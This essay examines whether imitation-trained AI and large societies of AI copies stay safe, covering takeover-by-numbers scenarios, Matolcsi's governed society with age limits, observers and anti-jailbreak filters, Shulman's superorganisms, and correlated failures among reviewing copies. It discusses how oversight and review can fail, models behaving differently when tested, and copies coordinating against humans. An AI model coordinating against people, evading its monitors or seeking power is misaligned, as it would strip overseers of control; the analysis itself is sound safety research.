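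The other is imitation. The AI does impressive things because skilled people have done them, and it isn't ruthless by default because the people it imitates aren't. Byrnes thinks language models get almost all their ability from imitation, through their initial training on human text, and very little from later reward training. He also thinks imitation can't take an AI far beyond what people have already worked out.

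Byrnes sees two ways forward and finds both alarming. Language models may keep relying on imitation and never become superintelligent, in which case some other kind of AI eventually will, through goal-directed search. Or someone may give language models the full power of that search, and they would become ruthless by default. He expects the first. On either path, an imitator's decency and its limits both come from the human record it imitates, so a developer who gets past the limits also loses the reason to expect decency.

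The premise about where language models get their ability is easy to dispute. Cohen and colleagues describe the leading models as reward-trained agents tied to a predictive model, which puts them somewhere between Byrnes's two options. One commenter noted that reward training makes up a growing part of the process, so the papers Byrnes cites against its importance may not stay relevant for long. Byrnes replied to a similar challenge that a company could use far more computation for reward training than for the initial training without erasing what the model had learned from people.

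He also named some results that would count against his view. If a company skipped human text, used reward training from the start and got an AI that wasn't ruthless, he would "DEFINITELY feel confused". He would probably feel confused if reward training made an AI's chain of thought unrecognisable in any language and the AI still wasn't ruthless. He did not promise to change his mind in either case, but these experiments are possible, unlike rerunning human history with more powerful humans.

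### A good imitation would also invent

The best objection in the comments is that people can do things no one has done before. Nobody showed the first writers how to write. A perfect imitator of people could therefore invent writing if it didn't already exist, and could go arbitrarily far beyond its training data just by imitating people faithfully. If a language model can't do this, the commenter argued, it is a bad imitator, and Byrnes has described a fault in language models rather than a limit on imitation.

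Byrnes replied with the example of an imaginary student called Joe. A language model can imitate Joe as he is today or after a month of studying category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, but it is not good at imitating how he changes during that month. After seeing the diaries of 1,000 people who had learned category theory, it would know the subject and all the usual beginners' mistakes. But Byrnes doesn't think it would have learned how to learn, at least not well enough to invent a new field.

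The commenter then asked whether an AI could learn by imitation the process people use to invent things. That process does pursue goals, and human social instincts keep it from being ruthless. If an AI copied both the process and the instincts, Byrnes's two options would no longer cover every case. Byrnes replies with a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend thousands of years in a sealed box. He argues that an AI that keeps learning needs some rule for deciding which new ideas to keep, and that this rule would gradually replace what the AI had learned from people.

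The objection seems to succeed for an exact emulation, which would invent things the way the original person did, with the same social instincts. Byrnes himself says that people built the whole modern economy through consequentialism, and that evolution made them non-ruthless by giving them those instincts. So at least one kind of mind can do open-ended invention without being a ruthless sociopath. He is less sure that engineers can make another. He says that, for all he knows, a nice human might have to grow up with a human body, in a human community, "at human speed". An emulation of an adult would already have grown up that way, but an AI that learned its character at 50 times human speed would not have.

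If a good imitator can invent whatever people could eventually invent, its decency need not depend on limited ability. But anyone who uses this objection to defend imitators must also accept that the limit on their ability is no longer much of a safety benefit. People have produced nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, and a faithful imitator with enough time might produce the next invention of that kind.

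### Many copies under one ceiling

Limiting each copy's ability doesn't limit the number of copies. Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, argued that AIs of merely human ability could overpower civilisation through their numbers. He assumed that they were coordinating against us and set aside why they would want to.

Karnofsky imagined that around 2036 a developer would build an AI able to do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. Drawing on a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra, he assumed that training it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy would take about 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power used for training could then provide

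10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of running time,

which is about 300 million years. In other words, the developer could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. By Karnofsky's comparison, that is more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and run more copies.

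The answer is only as reliable as the two assumed computing requirements. If each copy took 100 times as much computation to run, the same hardware would support about three million. The difference may not matter much. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a response by a self-described non-specialist, finds the takeover plausible but suggests that the conclusion doesn't depend on such enormous numbers.

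Estimates from 2025 and 2026 are of a similar size, though they measure different things. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated that the company could deploy tens of millions, but only on a narrow set of tasks. According to *Economic impact of AI*, Epoch AI's overview of its research, Jason Li estimated in 2026 that the memory for AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 33–171 million agents at once on the most advanced models, or billions on efficient open ones. Li's figure isn't a direct update of Karnofsky's, because Li counted memory shipments, while Karnofsky counted what a single developer could run on its training hardware.

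An agent can also run without being a human-level worker. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* records that in November 2026 Kelly Hong tested six models on real tasks from the organisation's own work, and none met its standard for an employee. It therefore seems that the hardware for something like Karnofsky's population is arriving well before 2036, but the worker he imagined does not exist yet. Once it does, speed could make up for smaller numbers. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes a powerful AI whose training resources could run millions of instances, each at roughly 10–100 times human speed, given the cluster sizes he expects by about 2027.

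Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion. He argues that if engineers can build an AI that does everything the mathematician John von Neumann could do, they can almost certainly build a million of them that think at superhuman speed and share what they know. Considered as one AI, the whole collection would already be a superintelligence. He adds that Jeff Bezos earned about $250 billion, so 100 AIs of the same ability could in principle earn $25 trillion over 20 years. That figure is probably too high, because 100 copies of Bezos would compete for many of the same customers, but the group could be very powerful even if it earned far less.

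Byrnes calls imitative language models non-ruthless but incapable of superintelligence. This claim depends on the models being less capable than people, because they can't keep learning over months and years as people do. If they fully matched human ability, a large enough group of them would be superintelligent, as the example of the million von Neumanns shows.

That particular shortfall would limit the group as well as each copy. Byrnes imagines a long line of able people living before anyone had invented linear algebra. Each works for an hour, writes notes for the others and gets fired. He thinks they would never invent the subject, however many of them there were, because each would need much longer than an hour to absorb the ideas in the notes before adding to them. But this limit would disappear if engineers gave each copy a longer working life and a better memory, and a company that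 wants AIs to do long projects has an obvious reason to try.

Even copies that learned as well as people would face another limit. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, compares research with ordinary production. If a car maker doubles its workers, machines and land, it can build at least twice as many cars, because it can do everything twice. But two identical research teams may make the same discovery, and the second copy of a blueprint is mostly worthless. For example, if research output grew with the square root of the number of researchers, a million copies would achieve 1,000 times as much as one.

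A thousand times is still a lot, and many kinds of harm are more like building cars than making discoveries. A copy that has broken into one bank's computers can use the same method on the next bank, even though the method is no longer new. Trammell's limit is therefore a reason to expect slower technological progress from a population of copies, but only a weak reason to expect the population to be harmless.

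Karnofsky also answered the hope that many AIs would hold one another back, an argument Grilo later raised against Barnett. Karnofsky wrote that a balance of power is a reasonable reply to many frightening stories about new technology. But if the AIs share goals that differ from ours and are willing to coordinate, what matters is their total number and resources compared with those of humans. Grilo would presumably deny that good imitators would have such goals. That may be right, but it is a claim about their dispositions. If the copies can act together, a limit on each copy's ability can't provide the protection Barnett was counting on.

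### Which benefits need a ceiling

The table separates the limit on each copy's ability from a limit on the group's. Under the group limit, all the copies together can't do much more than the human organisations that supervise them, or do it much faster.

| Claimed benefit | Needs a ceiling on each copy? | Needs a ceiling on the group? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like values | No, unless Byrnes is right | No | Greater ability doesn't by itself change what an agent cares about, but Byrnes thinks it has to come from a ruthless source |
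| Refusal of what people would refuse | No, unless Byrnes is right | No, for a single refusal | An able copy can still say no, although the human record can't show whether it would turn down total power |
| Readable reasoning | Yes | Yes | Overseers have to understand each plan and have time to read it |
| Capability ceiling | It is this ceiling | Yes, if it is to prevent a takeover | Copies of ordinary ability could still win by numbers |
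| Pace and reach that leave time for correction | Only on its speed | Yes | Copies no cleverer than their supervisors can still act faster than supervisors can respond |

A "no" in the table means only that a benefit could survive without the ceiling. It might still fail for another reason. For example, a copy with perfectly human values could give in to temptations its demonstrators never faced.

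The "yes" answers about the group are harder to deal with, because training on human behaviour can make one copy act roughly like one person but doesn't stop a company from running ten million copies. The operator has to limit the number itself, and it gives up work it could have sold for each copy it leaves switched off.

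## The view that a carefully governed society of copies stays safe

An operator who won't limit the number of copies could try to govern them instead. *The IABIED statement is not literally true* (David Matolcsi, 2025) sketches a society in which billions of copies of a decent person keep one another decent. Matolcsi works at the European AI Office and wrote the post in a personal capacity.

Matolcsi was answering *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Soares that Carlsmith also criticised. Its central claim is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. Matolcsi takes this to mean that, in that case, everyone's death is more than 90% likely. To refute the claim, he needs only one design that current techniques might produce, that counts as a superintelligence, and that has a better than 10% chance of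 leaving humanity alive.

### From trustworthy friends to a superintelligence

His argument has eight steps:

1. Some of his friends are clever enough, and good enough at working in large teams, that billions of emulations of them running at 100 times human speed would soon surpass humanity in economic, scientific and military ability.
2. Some of those friends are also decent enough that their emulations probably wouldn't kill everyone.
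3. With techniques like current ones, engineers will probably be able to build AIs that match these friends in ability and teamwork, and also in decency over a period of years under normal conditions.
4. Billions of these AIs at 100 times human speed would then surpass humanity as well.
5. Such a collective fits the book's definition of a superintelligence, which requires a mind to be far better than any person at nearly all kinds of predicting and steering events.
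6. The collective probably wouldn't kill everyone, provided that it took the same precautions as the emulations.
7. Running an AI faster and in more copies still counts as using something like current techniques.
8. So it is possible to build a superintelligence with such techniques that is not overwhelmingly likely to kill everyone.

Matolcsi uses the emulations as a comparison, not as part of the design, and he knows that nobody can make them with current techniques. The comparison makes sense because readers have firm opinions about how their friends would behave and hardly any about how a billion language models would.

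One objection to step 5 is that a crowd isn't a mind, which Matolcsi calls an annoying semantic argument. He expects that within a decade the collective could make two strawberries identical down to the cell, a task Yudkowsky once used to mark the level of ability nobody knows how to reach safely. It hardly matters that a big computer has many parts if it can do that and outwit every general.

He thinks step 3 is the most contentious. In his story, developers give the AIs test tasks that last for months, catch them when they occasionally misbehave, and retrain them. He considers this fairly safe because each copy is only about as capable as one of his friends, who couldn't take over the world alone or even get past a large company's security. He also thinks a human-level AI would find it hard to keep a secret plan intact through training without its makers noticing.

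Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize the moment when AIs first become able to take over, because whatever engineers learned before it may stop being true. In Matolcsi's story, that moment comes when the operator goes from running one copy at human speed to running billions at 100 times human speed. He agrees that good behaviour might not continue after the change, but sees no reason to think it almost certainly won't.

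### What each precaution guards against

Most of the precautions guard against value drift, in which a copy starts with the original person's values and gradually loses them as it lives through things the original never did. The society therefore switches off every copy after twenty subjective years, which take 73 calendar days at 100 times human speed.

A rough calculation shows how much the limit reduces drift. If a copy's values wander at random, their typical distance from the original's grows with the square root of time. After twenty subjective years, a copy has drifted about 4.5 times as far as it had after one year. Without the limit, a copy that ran for ten calendar years would live for 1,000 subjective years and drift about 32 times as far as it had after one year. If experience instead pushes values steadily in one direction, these multiples are 20 and 1,000, so the limit matters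 much more.

An age limit alone would still allow a society made up mostly of older copies that had drifted together. Matolcsi would therefore keep most of the population under one subjective year old, so that the majority always closely resembles the original person. Each older copy would also have one of these younger copies observing it. A copy that stayed for the full twenty years would have at least nineteen such observers in succession.

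The observers are useful because their standards don't shift with the group's. People in an office who have slowly grown used to cutting corners won't notice that they're doing it, but a new arrival might. But the observers are also inexperienced. A copy with a few months on the job would recognise a plan to release a plague, but it might miss a subtle flaw in a design by someone who has worked on nothing else for fifteen years.

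Every rule reduces output, so a team that kept its veterans for forty years or worked without observers could get more done, and other teams would feel pressure to follow. The copies therefore agree not to compete in this way, but their agreement doesn't stop a rival outside the society from running its own copies without limits. Matolcsi accepts that the rules reduce output somewhat, but he thinks billions of clever people working for twenty years each would still be very powerful.

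The AI version needs one more precaution, because AIs can fail in ways that people don't. A jailbreak is a piece of text that gets a model to abandon its refusals, and a universal jailbreak would work on every copy. Matolcsi suggests that each copy should install slightly different filters and slightly different paraphrasers, which reword incoming text before the copy reads it. A jailbreak that depends on exact wording would fail on many of the copies. He expects more copies to notice that something is wrong than to fall for the jailbreak. However, extra reviewers help much less if they all share a weakness.

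### An argument, and not a plan

Matolcsi doesn't recommend this plan. In a reply under the post, he called it "deeply irresponsible", with a worryingly high chance of causing extinction or some other very bad outcome, even if humanity promised to build nothing more powerful afterwards. He claims only that it has at least a 10% chance of succeeding. If the plan depended on four independent steps, each with a 60% chance of holding, it would succeed only about 13% of the time, and his claim would still be true.

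He also doubts that developers who have human-level AIs will wait for years while billions of copies work under careful rules. He expects them to try to build faster and cleverer minds, and he thinks the most efficient way to do that will probably produce minds that are more unified and more dangerous. He concedes that this makes his objection "kind of irrelevant in practice".

One critic compared the post to answering a warning about nuclear war by saying that the great powers could fire all their missiles into the ocean. Matolcsi replied that Yudkowsky and Soares conflate the claim that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence safely with the claim that nobody can do it safely while racing against reckless rivals. He is right that these are different problems. If the first claim is true, even a patient world government would fail, whereas an enforceable treaty could do a lot to address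 the second.

### Shulman's superorganisms

The idea of restarting copies to prevent drift is at least fifteen years older than Matolcsi's post. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) predicted that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

Shulman started with productivity. People work much better when they are rested and interested, so an operator could save an emulation's state when it was at its best. For each short task, the operator would start a copy from the saved state, let it do the task, and delete it. He thought this might raise output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour.

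The same method produces copies with trusted motives. Every copy starts with the loyalties and habits of the saved state. The operator can examine some copies exhaustively with psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of the software. If they pass, the operator can start any number of others from the same state and delete each one before experience changes its values.

Staged situations could provide some of the evidence about total power that history doesn't. An operator could put an emulation in a convincing virtual world and let it believe that it controlled humanity, though a clever emulation might suspect a test. No one can stage the experience of belonging to a society of billions without running such a society.

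Shulman drew a hopeful conclusion and a frightening one. The hopeful one is that identical, tested copies could solve problems of trust that people can't. Suppose two hostile countries want to limit a dangerous technology, but neither will admit the other's inspectors for fear of spying. They could send joint teams of copies, running inside a program whose code everyone can read. The copies could send only short public messages, which would make it hard to smuggle out secrets. Operators would also regularly return them to their saved states, so that they forgot what they had seen. Any inspector could still report a breach. Shulman thought arrangements like this might eventually join many superorganisms into a singleton, which could stop the kind of competition that erodes human values.

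A superorganism could use the same abilities to override human values. A government could staff its army, police and bureaucracy with copies of one saved state, perhaps with one copy watching each resident. It might use them to enforce a liberal constitution or, in Shulman's words, "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". A superorganism could also be more willing to start a war. Ordinary people would regard attacking as a disaster if retaliation would kill 90% of their population, but a group that deletes and replaces its members every day might not.

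Resetting therefore preserves the saved state's values, good or bad. Shulman advised shaping the first emulations through careful selection, testing and cultivation, before competition or copying had gone far.

That selection wouldn't pick ordinary people, because the members have to accept deletion. Shulman cited a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. A little over a third believed or leaned towards believing that the person survives, and slightly fewer that the person dies. People who would accept deletion millions of times, as long as copies carry on the work, are rarer than people who think the machine is harmless. Shulman also expected operators to train the copies to be more willing to accept deletion. That training would begin to change the human character that was supposed to make the copies trustworthy.

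Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that copies with perfectly matched values can still coordinate poorly, and that both evolution and human organisations achieve much more loyalty in small groups than in large ones. He also thought there was an easier way to get copies to accept their deaths, since people can agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy is made. This fits Matolcsi's twenty-year limit fairly well, although it relies on a copy still respecting the agreement in its twentieth year.

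Hanson also noted a drawback of short lives. Copies that adapt to different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. If the operator keeps restarting a single version, much of that learning disappears. Shulman suggested avoiding this by training thousands or millions of copies with different methods, building the next generation's template from the best performers, and deleting the rest. But then the template changes with each generation. If the operator selects for productivity alone, motives may change too, and resetting a copy will no longer bring back the person the operator originally trusted.

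### What people are like outside familiar conditions

Even a perfect reset only restores the original person. The computer engineer Wei Dai has argued that people may be trustworthy only in conditions like those they are used to. The entry *Human safety problem* on the online wiki Issawiki defines the term as the human counterpart of an AI safety problem. For example, a cleaning robot that learned its job in a factory may behave dangerously in an office, and a person may also behave badly in a situation unlike any they have learned to deal with. One comment on the page describes humans as safe only in the sense that they have passed certain tests on "a very narrow distribution of inputs".

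Dai worries that even helpful AIs could give people so much power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up. AIs could also offer them temptations far stronger than today's video games, or arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Emulations could face the same problems, and copies running at 100 times human speed would face them sooner.

Dai gives the example of a player who discovers that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be conscious. He asks whether the player may switch it off, whether saving the game first helps if the player never plans to resume it, and whether it matters that another copy is running with identical creatures in it. Dai doubts that anyone's intuitions are reliable here, because people developed them in a world without such cases. Matolcsi's society would face these questions routinely, since its main precaution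 is to switch off minds just like those of the people who run it. Two equally kind people might give opposite answers today without anyone noticing, but it would matter a great deal which of them was copied to create the society.

A commenter defended gut feelings as the real safety check, arguing that someone might hold a grand theory that justifies killing a whole class of people but would still feel that they shouldn't do it. Dai came to think that instinct and explicit reasoning should check each other, though he warned elsewhere that both can be wrong in the same direction.

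Another comment that Issawiki quotes suggests that people are friendly largely because it helps them cooperate with others of similar power, and that they often stop being friendly when they become much more powerful. If so, an AI that faithfully imitated ordinary human friendliness would become unfriendly as it gained power, even if nobody manipulated it and it never altered itself.

If this is right, the precautions protect the copies from one another better than they protect everyone else. The copies have about equal power, so the usual human reasons for fairness apply among them. But people outside couldn't retaliate against the collective, and it might not need them for anything. Young observers could catch a copy that power had gradually corrupted, but they wouldn't help against a selfish streak that the original person always had but never got the chance to show, because every observer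 would share it. One commenter on Matolcsi's post added that some people get power by pretending to be safe with it, which makes choosing the original even harder.

Dai thinks an emulation could be safer than the real person if its operators kept it in a familiar, safe and supportive virtual environment, with other people for company. There it wouldn't face sudden changes, and powerful outsiders couldn't manipulate it. Christiano pointed out in the same discussion that it could still take on new experiences when it judged itself ready.

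But Dai meant these sheltered people to be a source of judgement. He proposed building an AI whose final goal refers to what such a group would conclude on reflection. Because running the emulations would take too much computation, the AI would meanwhile learn from actual people. Matolcsi's copies have to do science, run an economy and defend themselves, and a copy can't design weapons for a rapidly changing world while living quietly in a familiar town. A society could combine the two ideas by having a small sheltered council review the workers' major decisions. But someone would still have to describe each decision to the council, and its members would be judging a world they had never lived in.

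### One person and a civilisation

Byrnes wrote the most useful objection under Matolcsi's post, mainly as an account of how Yudkowsky and Soares would reply. He said that a civilisation of human-level systems is quite different from a single one, and that many new things can go wrong in it. For instance, the civilisation might create a different and much more powerful AI with terrible goals, as humans seem likely to do now.

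The age limit wouldn't stop the copies from building a dangerous machine. The people now trying to build superintelligence haven't drifted away from human values over centuries, and a fresh copy of someone who would build such a machine would build it too. It might help to copy a person who takes the danger seriously and to have the copies agree not to build one. Speed makes a mistake here worse, and another commenter feared that billions of fast, clever humans would get us all killed in months instead of years. A more hopeful commenter observed that the machine would endanger the copies too, so they would have their own reasons to forbid it. They might also be better than humans at keeping to a pause.

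A commenter called plex raised a problem that would affect even perfect emulations. A huge population of humanlike minds, all starting from one friendly person, would be very different from any society that has existed, and plex expected extreme effects from ideas that spread because they are catchy, whether or not they are true or good. The precautions help only partly, because what a copy wrote remains after it is switched off, and new copies learn the society's existing laws, manuals, slogans and habits.

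At 100 times human speed, ten calendar years give this culture 1,000 years to change, or fifty twenty-year lifetimes. Human societies also restart their members in a sense, since every generation begins with babies who differ little from those born a thousand years earlier, yet human customs and beliefs have changed enormously. A fresh copy has an adult's settled values and should be harder to mould than a baby, but nobody knows whether that advantage is enough to keep the society safe.

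Another commenter, J Bostock, thought that a collective of language models would go "horrendously". His example was the "infinite backrooms", experiments in which language models talk to each other for a very long time. The models quickly move away from anything resembling ordinary human conversation and end up talking mostly about spirals, candles and the void. Matolcsi replied that these conversations have almost no structure. He proposed adding fresh copies that read only the last few messages, are told to notice when the others wander off topic, and can warn or replace them. He expected the conversation to then stay fairly normal, though the AIs might start repeating themselves.

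This would be worth trying, and anyone with access to a language model could do it. A success would be more convincing if the experimenters also looked for slow changes. An observer that sees only a few messages can recognise nonsense, but it can't tell that a group has moved from protecting people to controlling them in small steps that each looked reasonable.

A further comment explains why fresh observers might fail even if they work at first. Constantly introducing new copies stops older ideas from taking hold, but it favours any text that reliably persuades newcomers. The copies might also share useful ways of thinking that gradually change their goals. Or their idea of what is right might change only after they have had great power for a while. A newcomer would then see nothing wrong until it had been in the same position, and by that point it would agree with the others.

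One commenter argued that identical minds share their biases, so even sincerely kind copies could cause a catastrophe they didn't intend. The obvious remedy is to copy several very different people, but Shulman's hopeful conclusion depends on copies whose motives are identical and tested. With a hundred originals, the operator has a hundred characters to test. Groups of copies may also disagree or form factions, and outsiders may try to turn them against one another. A society could staff each team with copies of one person and have teams copied from different people check each other's work, although this gives up some of the easy trust that made copies attractive.

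Real people are too slow to provide the missing variety. If two billion copies ran at 100 times human speed and every person on Earth spent an hour a day supervising them, the copies would get about one hour of human attention for every 600 hours they lived through. One commenter asked what would happen if an AI's niceness depended partly on regular dealings with humans, and each copy dealt with them perhaps a thousand times less often. Matolcsi agreed that a giant collective at 100 times human speed isn't "normal conditions", so he treats its good behaviour as a separate step from the good behaviour of one AI.

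### From emulations to language models

Some of the argument applies easily to language models. A model's parameters are a saved state, and each new run can start from the same one. Developers can also put copies through staged situations, as Shulman imagined, though a model may behave differently if it detects the test. Neither working in large teams nor working under an age limit requires a human brain.

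Human motives don't carry over so easily. An exact emulation would be kind for whatever reasons the original person is kind. Byrnes argues in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that if people can reach a good future, sufficiently human-like AIs probably can too, and that if people can't, we are in trouble anyway. But he calls writing code that gives an AI good social motives an unsolved problem. Matolcsi assumes in step 3 that ordinary training will produce something close enough without anyone solving this problem.

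Carlsmith gives some support for that assumption. Because language models start from human writing, they have concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early on, and these may shape their motives. Evolution, by contrast, couldn't aim human motives directly at spreading genes, because early humans had no concept of genes. He also observes that good behaviour in current models extends fairly well to new situations. However, a model can understand honesty without caring about it. Carlsmith also found some of the models' written reasoning in tests for scheming rather creepy, which fits his suspicion that their motives are strange.

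Matolcsi and Bostock disagreed about how much this matters. Bostock expects emulations to extend human values to new cases roughly as he would, because they are the same kind of thing as he is, and expects language models to extend them differently. He noted that people apply rules such as "don't lie" to other people but not to pets or bedbugs, so a collective might keep its rules and stop applying them to us. Matolcsi answered that he would have the collective build technology and protect humanity, and leave humans to decide what the future should be like. He said this requires a few simple commitments, above all not to kill people, and he expects fresh copies with those commitments to notice if part of the collective starts building weapons that could kill everyone. His reply is fairly convincing about weapons but weaker about harms that no simple rule covers, such as gradually taking decisions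 away from humans.

The age limits are the part that fits language models worst. Twenty years is a meaningful figure for an emulation because most of us know people who have stayed recognisably themselves that long, but it has no such basis for a language model. The backrooms suggest that some models can become very strange within a single long conversation. An operator would have to measure how long a model's behaviour holds up in its actual job and set the limit from that, which might be only a few hours.

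A short limit conflicts with the assumption that makes the collective so capable. Matolcsi imagines models that have good memories, learn efficiently from new examples and stay coherent for years. If a model's parameters stay fixed and the operator wipes its notes, restarting it removes everything it has picked up, including what it learned about its work. If the model keeps learning, it can become an expert, but its values can change along with its skills. The operator could save only the skills if there were a reliable way to separate them from the values. Hanson doubted that this would be easy in large minds generally, and neither Shulman's proposal nor Matolcsi's includes a way to do it.

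## How rare failures and shared errors add up across many copies

Even if copies could keep learning their jobs without losing the original person's character, their society could still do a great deal of harm, because nobody's character is perfectly reliable. A failure so rare that the original person would probably never commit it in a whole career can happen several times an hour in a large population of copies.

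### One in a million, many times over

Let *p* be the probability that a copy fails seriously in a single decision, for example by approving a dangerous drug dose. The copy avoids failure with probability 1 − *p*. If the decisions are independent, it avoids failure *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ,

and the expected number of failures is *np*. When *np* is far below 1, the two quantities are almost equal. When *np* is well above 1, at least one failure is practically certain.

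In a hypothetical example, a person makes 10,000 consequential decisions a year, each with a one in a million chance of going seriously wrong. They would have 0.01 expected failures a year and a 67% chance of finishing a forty-year career without any. Colleagues would call this person completely reliable and couldn't distinguish them from someone who never fails.

Now let the company from the first section run its 100,000 copies of this person at 50 times human speed. In a year they make

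100,000 × 50 × 10,000 = 50 billion decisions,

and one in a million of those is 50,000 failures, or one about every ten and a half minutes. No copy is any worse than the original.

To reduce the chance of any failure in a year to 1%, the company would need *p* to be about 2 × 10⁻¹³, five million times lower than the person's. It would struggle to show that it had succeeded, because after *N* decisions without a failure, an observer can be 95% confident only that *p* is below about 3/*N*. The whole population would have to work for 300 years without a failure to establish a rate that low.

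### Harms that can be repaired and harms that can't

Whether 50,000 failures a year is tolerable depends on how much harm each one does. If each is a wrong payment that takes an hour to fix, the company needs about 25 full-time staff to correct them, and it might reasonably decide the copies are worth it. But if each failure releases a deadly virus, the yearly total doesn't matter, because the first failure is already a catastrophe and will probably happen on the first morning.

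Many harms fall in between and can be repaired only if someone finds them quickly. A wrong figure in a shared database is easy to correct before other copies have relied on it. But if a human checker takes a day to find it, the copies will have had 50 days of their own time to build on it.

The expected number of failures doesn't depend on whether decisions are independent, but how they are spread over time does. If failures are independent, nearly every year has between 49,500 and 50,500 of them. If the copies instead fail only in one odd situation, which arises in one year out of a hundred and causes five million failures, the number still averages 50,000 a year. This second pattern is better if the harm is irreparable, since 99 years out of 100 pass safely, but much worse if the harm is repairable, because the 25 staff face a century of work all at once.

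Real agents' failures do seem to cluster. *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark on which AI agents that use computers can come into conflict with each other, scores each task with several separate checks. Twelve of the 15 models more often passed every check or failed at least four, and less often failed only a few, than they would have if their errors were independent. This suggests that an agent that fails has usually misunderstood the whole task.

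### A few situations carry much of the risk

A single failure rate hides large differences between situations. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore give every query its own probability *pᵢ* of producing a particular bad output. The chance of at least one bad output becomes

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *pₙ*).

They found that much of the risk often came from the few queries most likely to cause a failure. A developer can therefore test a thousand queries, see nothing wrong, and still have a model that fails badly on one query in 50,000.

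Their method for predicting such failures relies on the fact that a query can have some chance of producing a bad output even if it doesn't produce one during testing. They measure that probability for each test query, take the ten riskiest queries, and look at how the risk grows with the number of queries tried. For the riskiest query, −log *p* tends to shrink by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a one in a million chance of producing the bad output, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. Then −log *p* has fallen by a third. If it keeps falling by a third, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will have a chance of about one in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 a chance of about one in 60.

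Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the risk among 90,000, for requests such as instructions for making dangerous chemicals, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. They also wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for an assistant and forecast how likely the worst of these were to make it choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Those forecasts were off by about 5 percentage points on average. A factor of ten is a wide margin in safety engineering, but such a forecast is far better than assuming there will be no failures in 90,000 queries because there were none in 900.

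The simulated deployments were at most a thousand times the size of the test, and test and deployment queries came from the same source. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that such forecasts can be wrong when real use includes a rare kind of input missing from the tests, which is likely for copies that work mainly with other copies.

### Three reviewers with the same blind spot

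One remedy is to have copies check each other's work, but whether this helps depends on how similar their mistakes are. The chess imitator from the first section blunders 30% of the time, like the player it imitates. Two copies facing the same position choose their moves separately, so one may avoid a blunder that the other makes. But the copies share the same parameters, and if those parameters make the bad move 95% likely in some unusual position, nearly every copy will play it. In a large group of human players, who learned from different teachers and games, some would probably know the position.

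Suppose the company assigns three copies to review every decision, and each reviewer misses 10% of failures. If their misses are independent, all three miss a failure with probability

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

so only 50 of the 50,000 failures get through. Now suppose that half of each reviewer's misses are shared, meaning that 5% of failures are of a kind none of them can recognise. The three together then miss that 5%, plus about 0.01% by coincidence, and roughly 2,500 failures get through.

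More reviewers would barely help, because even a thousand with the same blind spot would let about 2,500 through. If the reviewers were independent, a fourth would cut the 50 to 5. A company that measured each reviewer's miss rate and multiplied the rates together would believe its system was fifty times safer than it is.

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) describes this kind of overlap with a single correlation, ρ, which is 0 when agents err independently and close to 1 when they nearly always err together. For the reviewers with the shared blind spot, ρ is about 0.47.

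### How far real models' errors overlap

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested the assumption that agents fail independently. It gave 6,000 tasks to two agents running the same small language model, with one agent handing its work to the other, and scored the results with fixed rules instead of another AI. The first agent failed 39.4% of the tasks and the second 37.2%. If the failures had been independent, both agents would have failed on 14.6% of the tasks. Both failed on 36.3%, which is a correlation of about 0.92.

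In a handoff, the first agent's bad work can cause the second to fail, which would inflate the overlap, but Bhardwaj and colleagues found the same effect in two other arrangements where the agents never saw each other's output. Using a different model for one agent reduced the association, but much of it remained. In the handoff, when at least one agent failed, both failed 90% of the time if they used the same model and 79% of the time if one used a model from another company. These were small models that failed more than a third of their tasks, so the exact percentages may not apply to a stronger model's rare failures.

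Some of this overlap would occur without copying, because some tasks are hard for everybody. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities independently write the same program for deciding whether to launch a missile interceptor. They ran the programs on a million test cases, and the programs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the entry test. In the million main test cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, while about 115 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the faulty programs contained the same geometrical mistake. To find the smallest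 circle around three points, they drew the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes bigger than necessary.

They then let every possible trio of programs decide by majority vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, so redundancy helped even though the failures were correlated. But it helped mostly with unusual mistakes, because a majority vote can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, which accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and any two sound programs could outvote it. The worst trio failed 419 times. A little under a third of the trios still failed on some inputs, and those trios averaged about 416 failures each.

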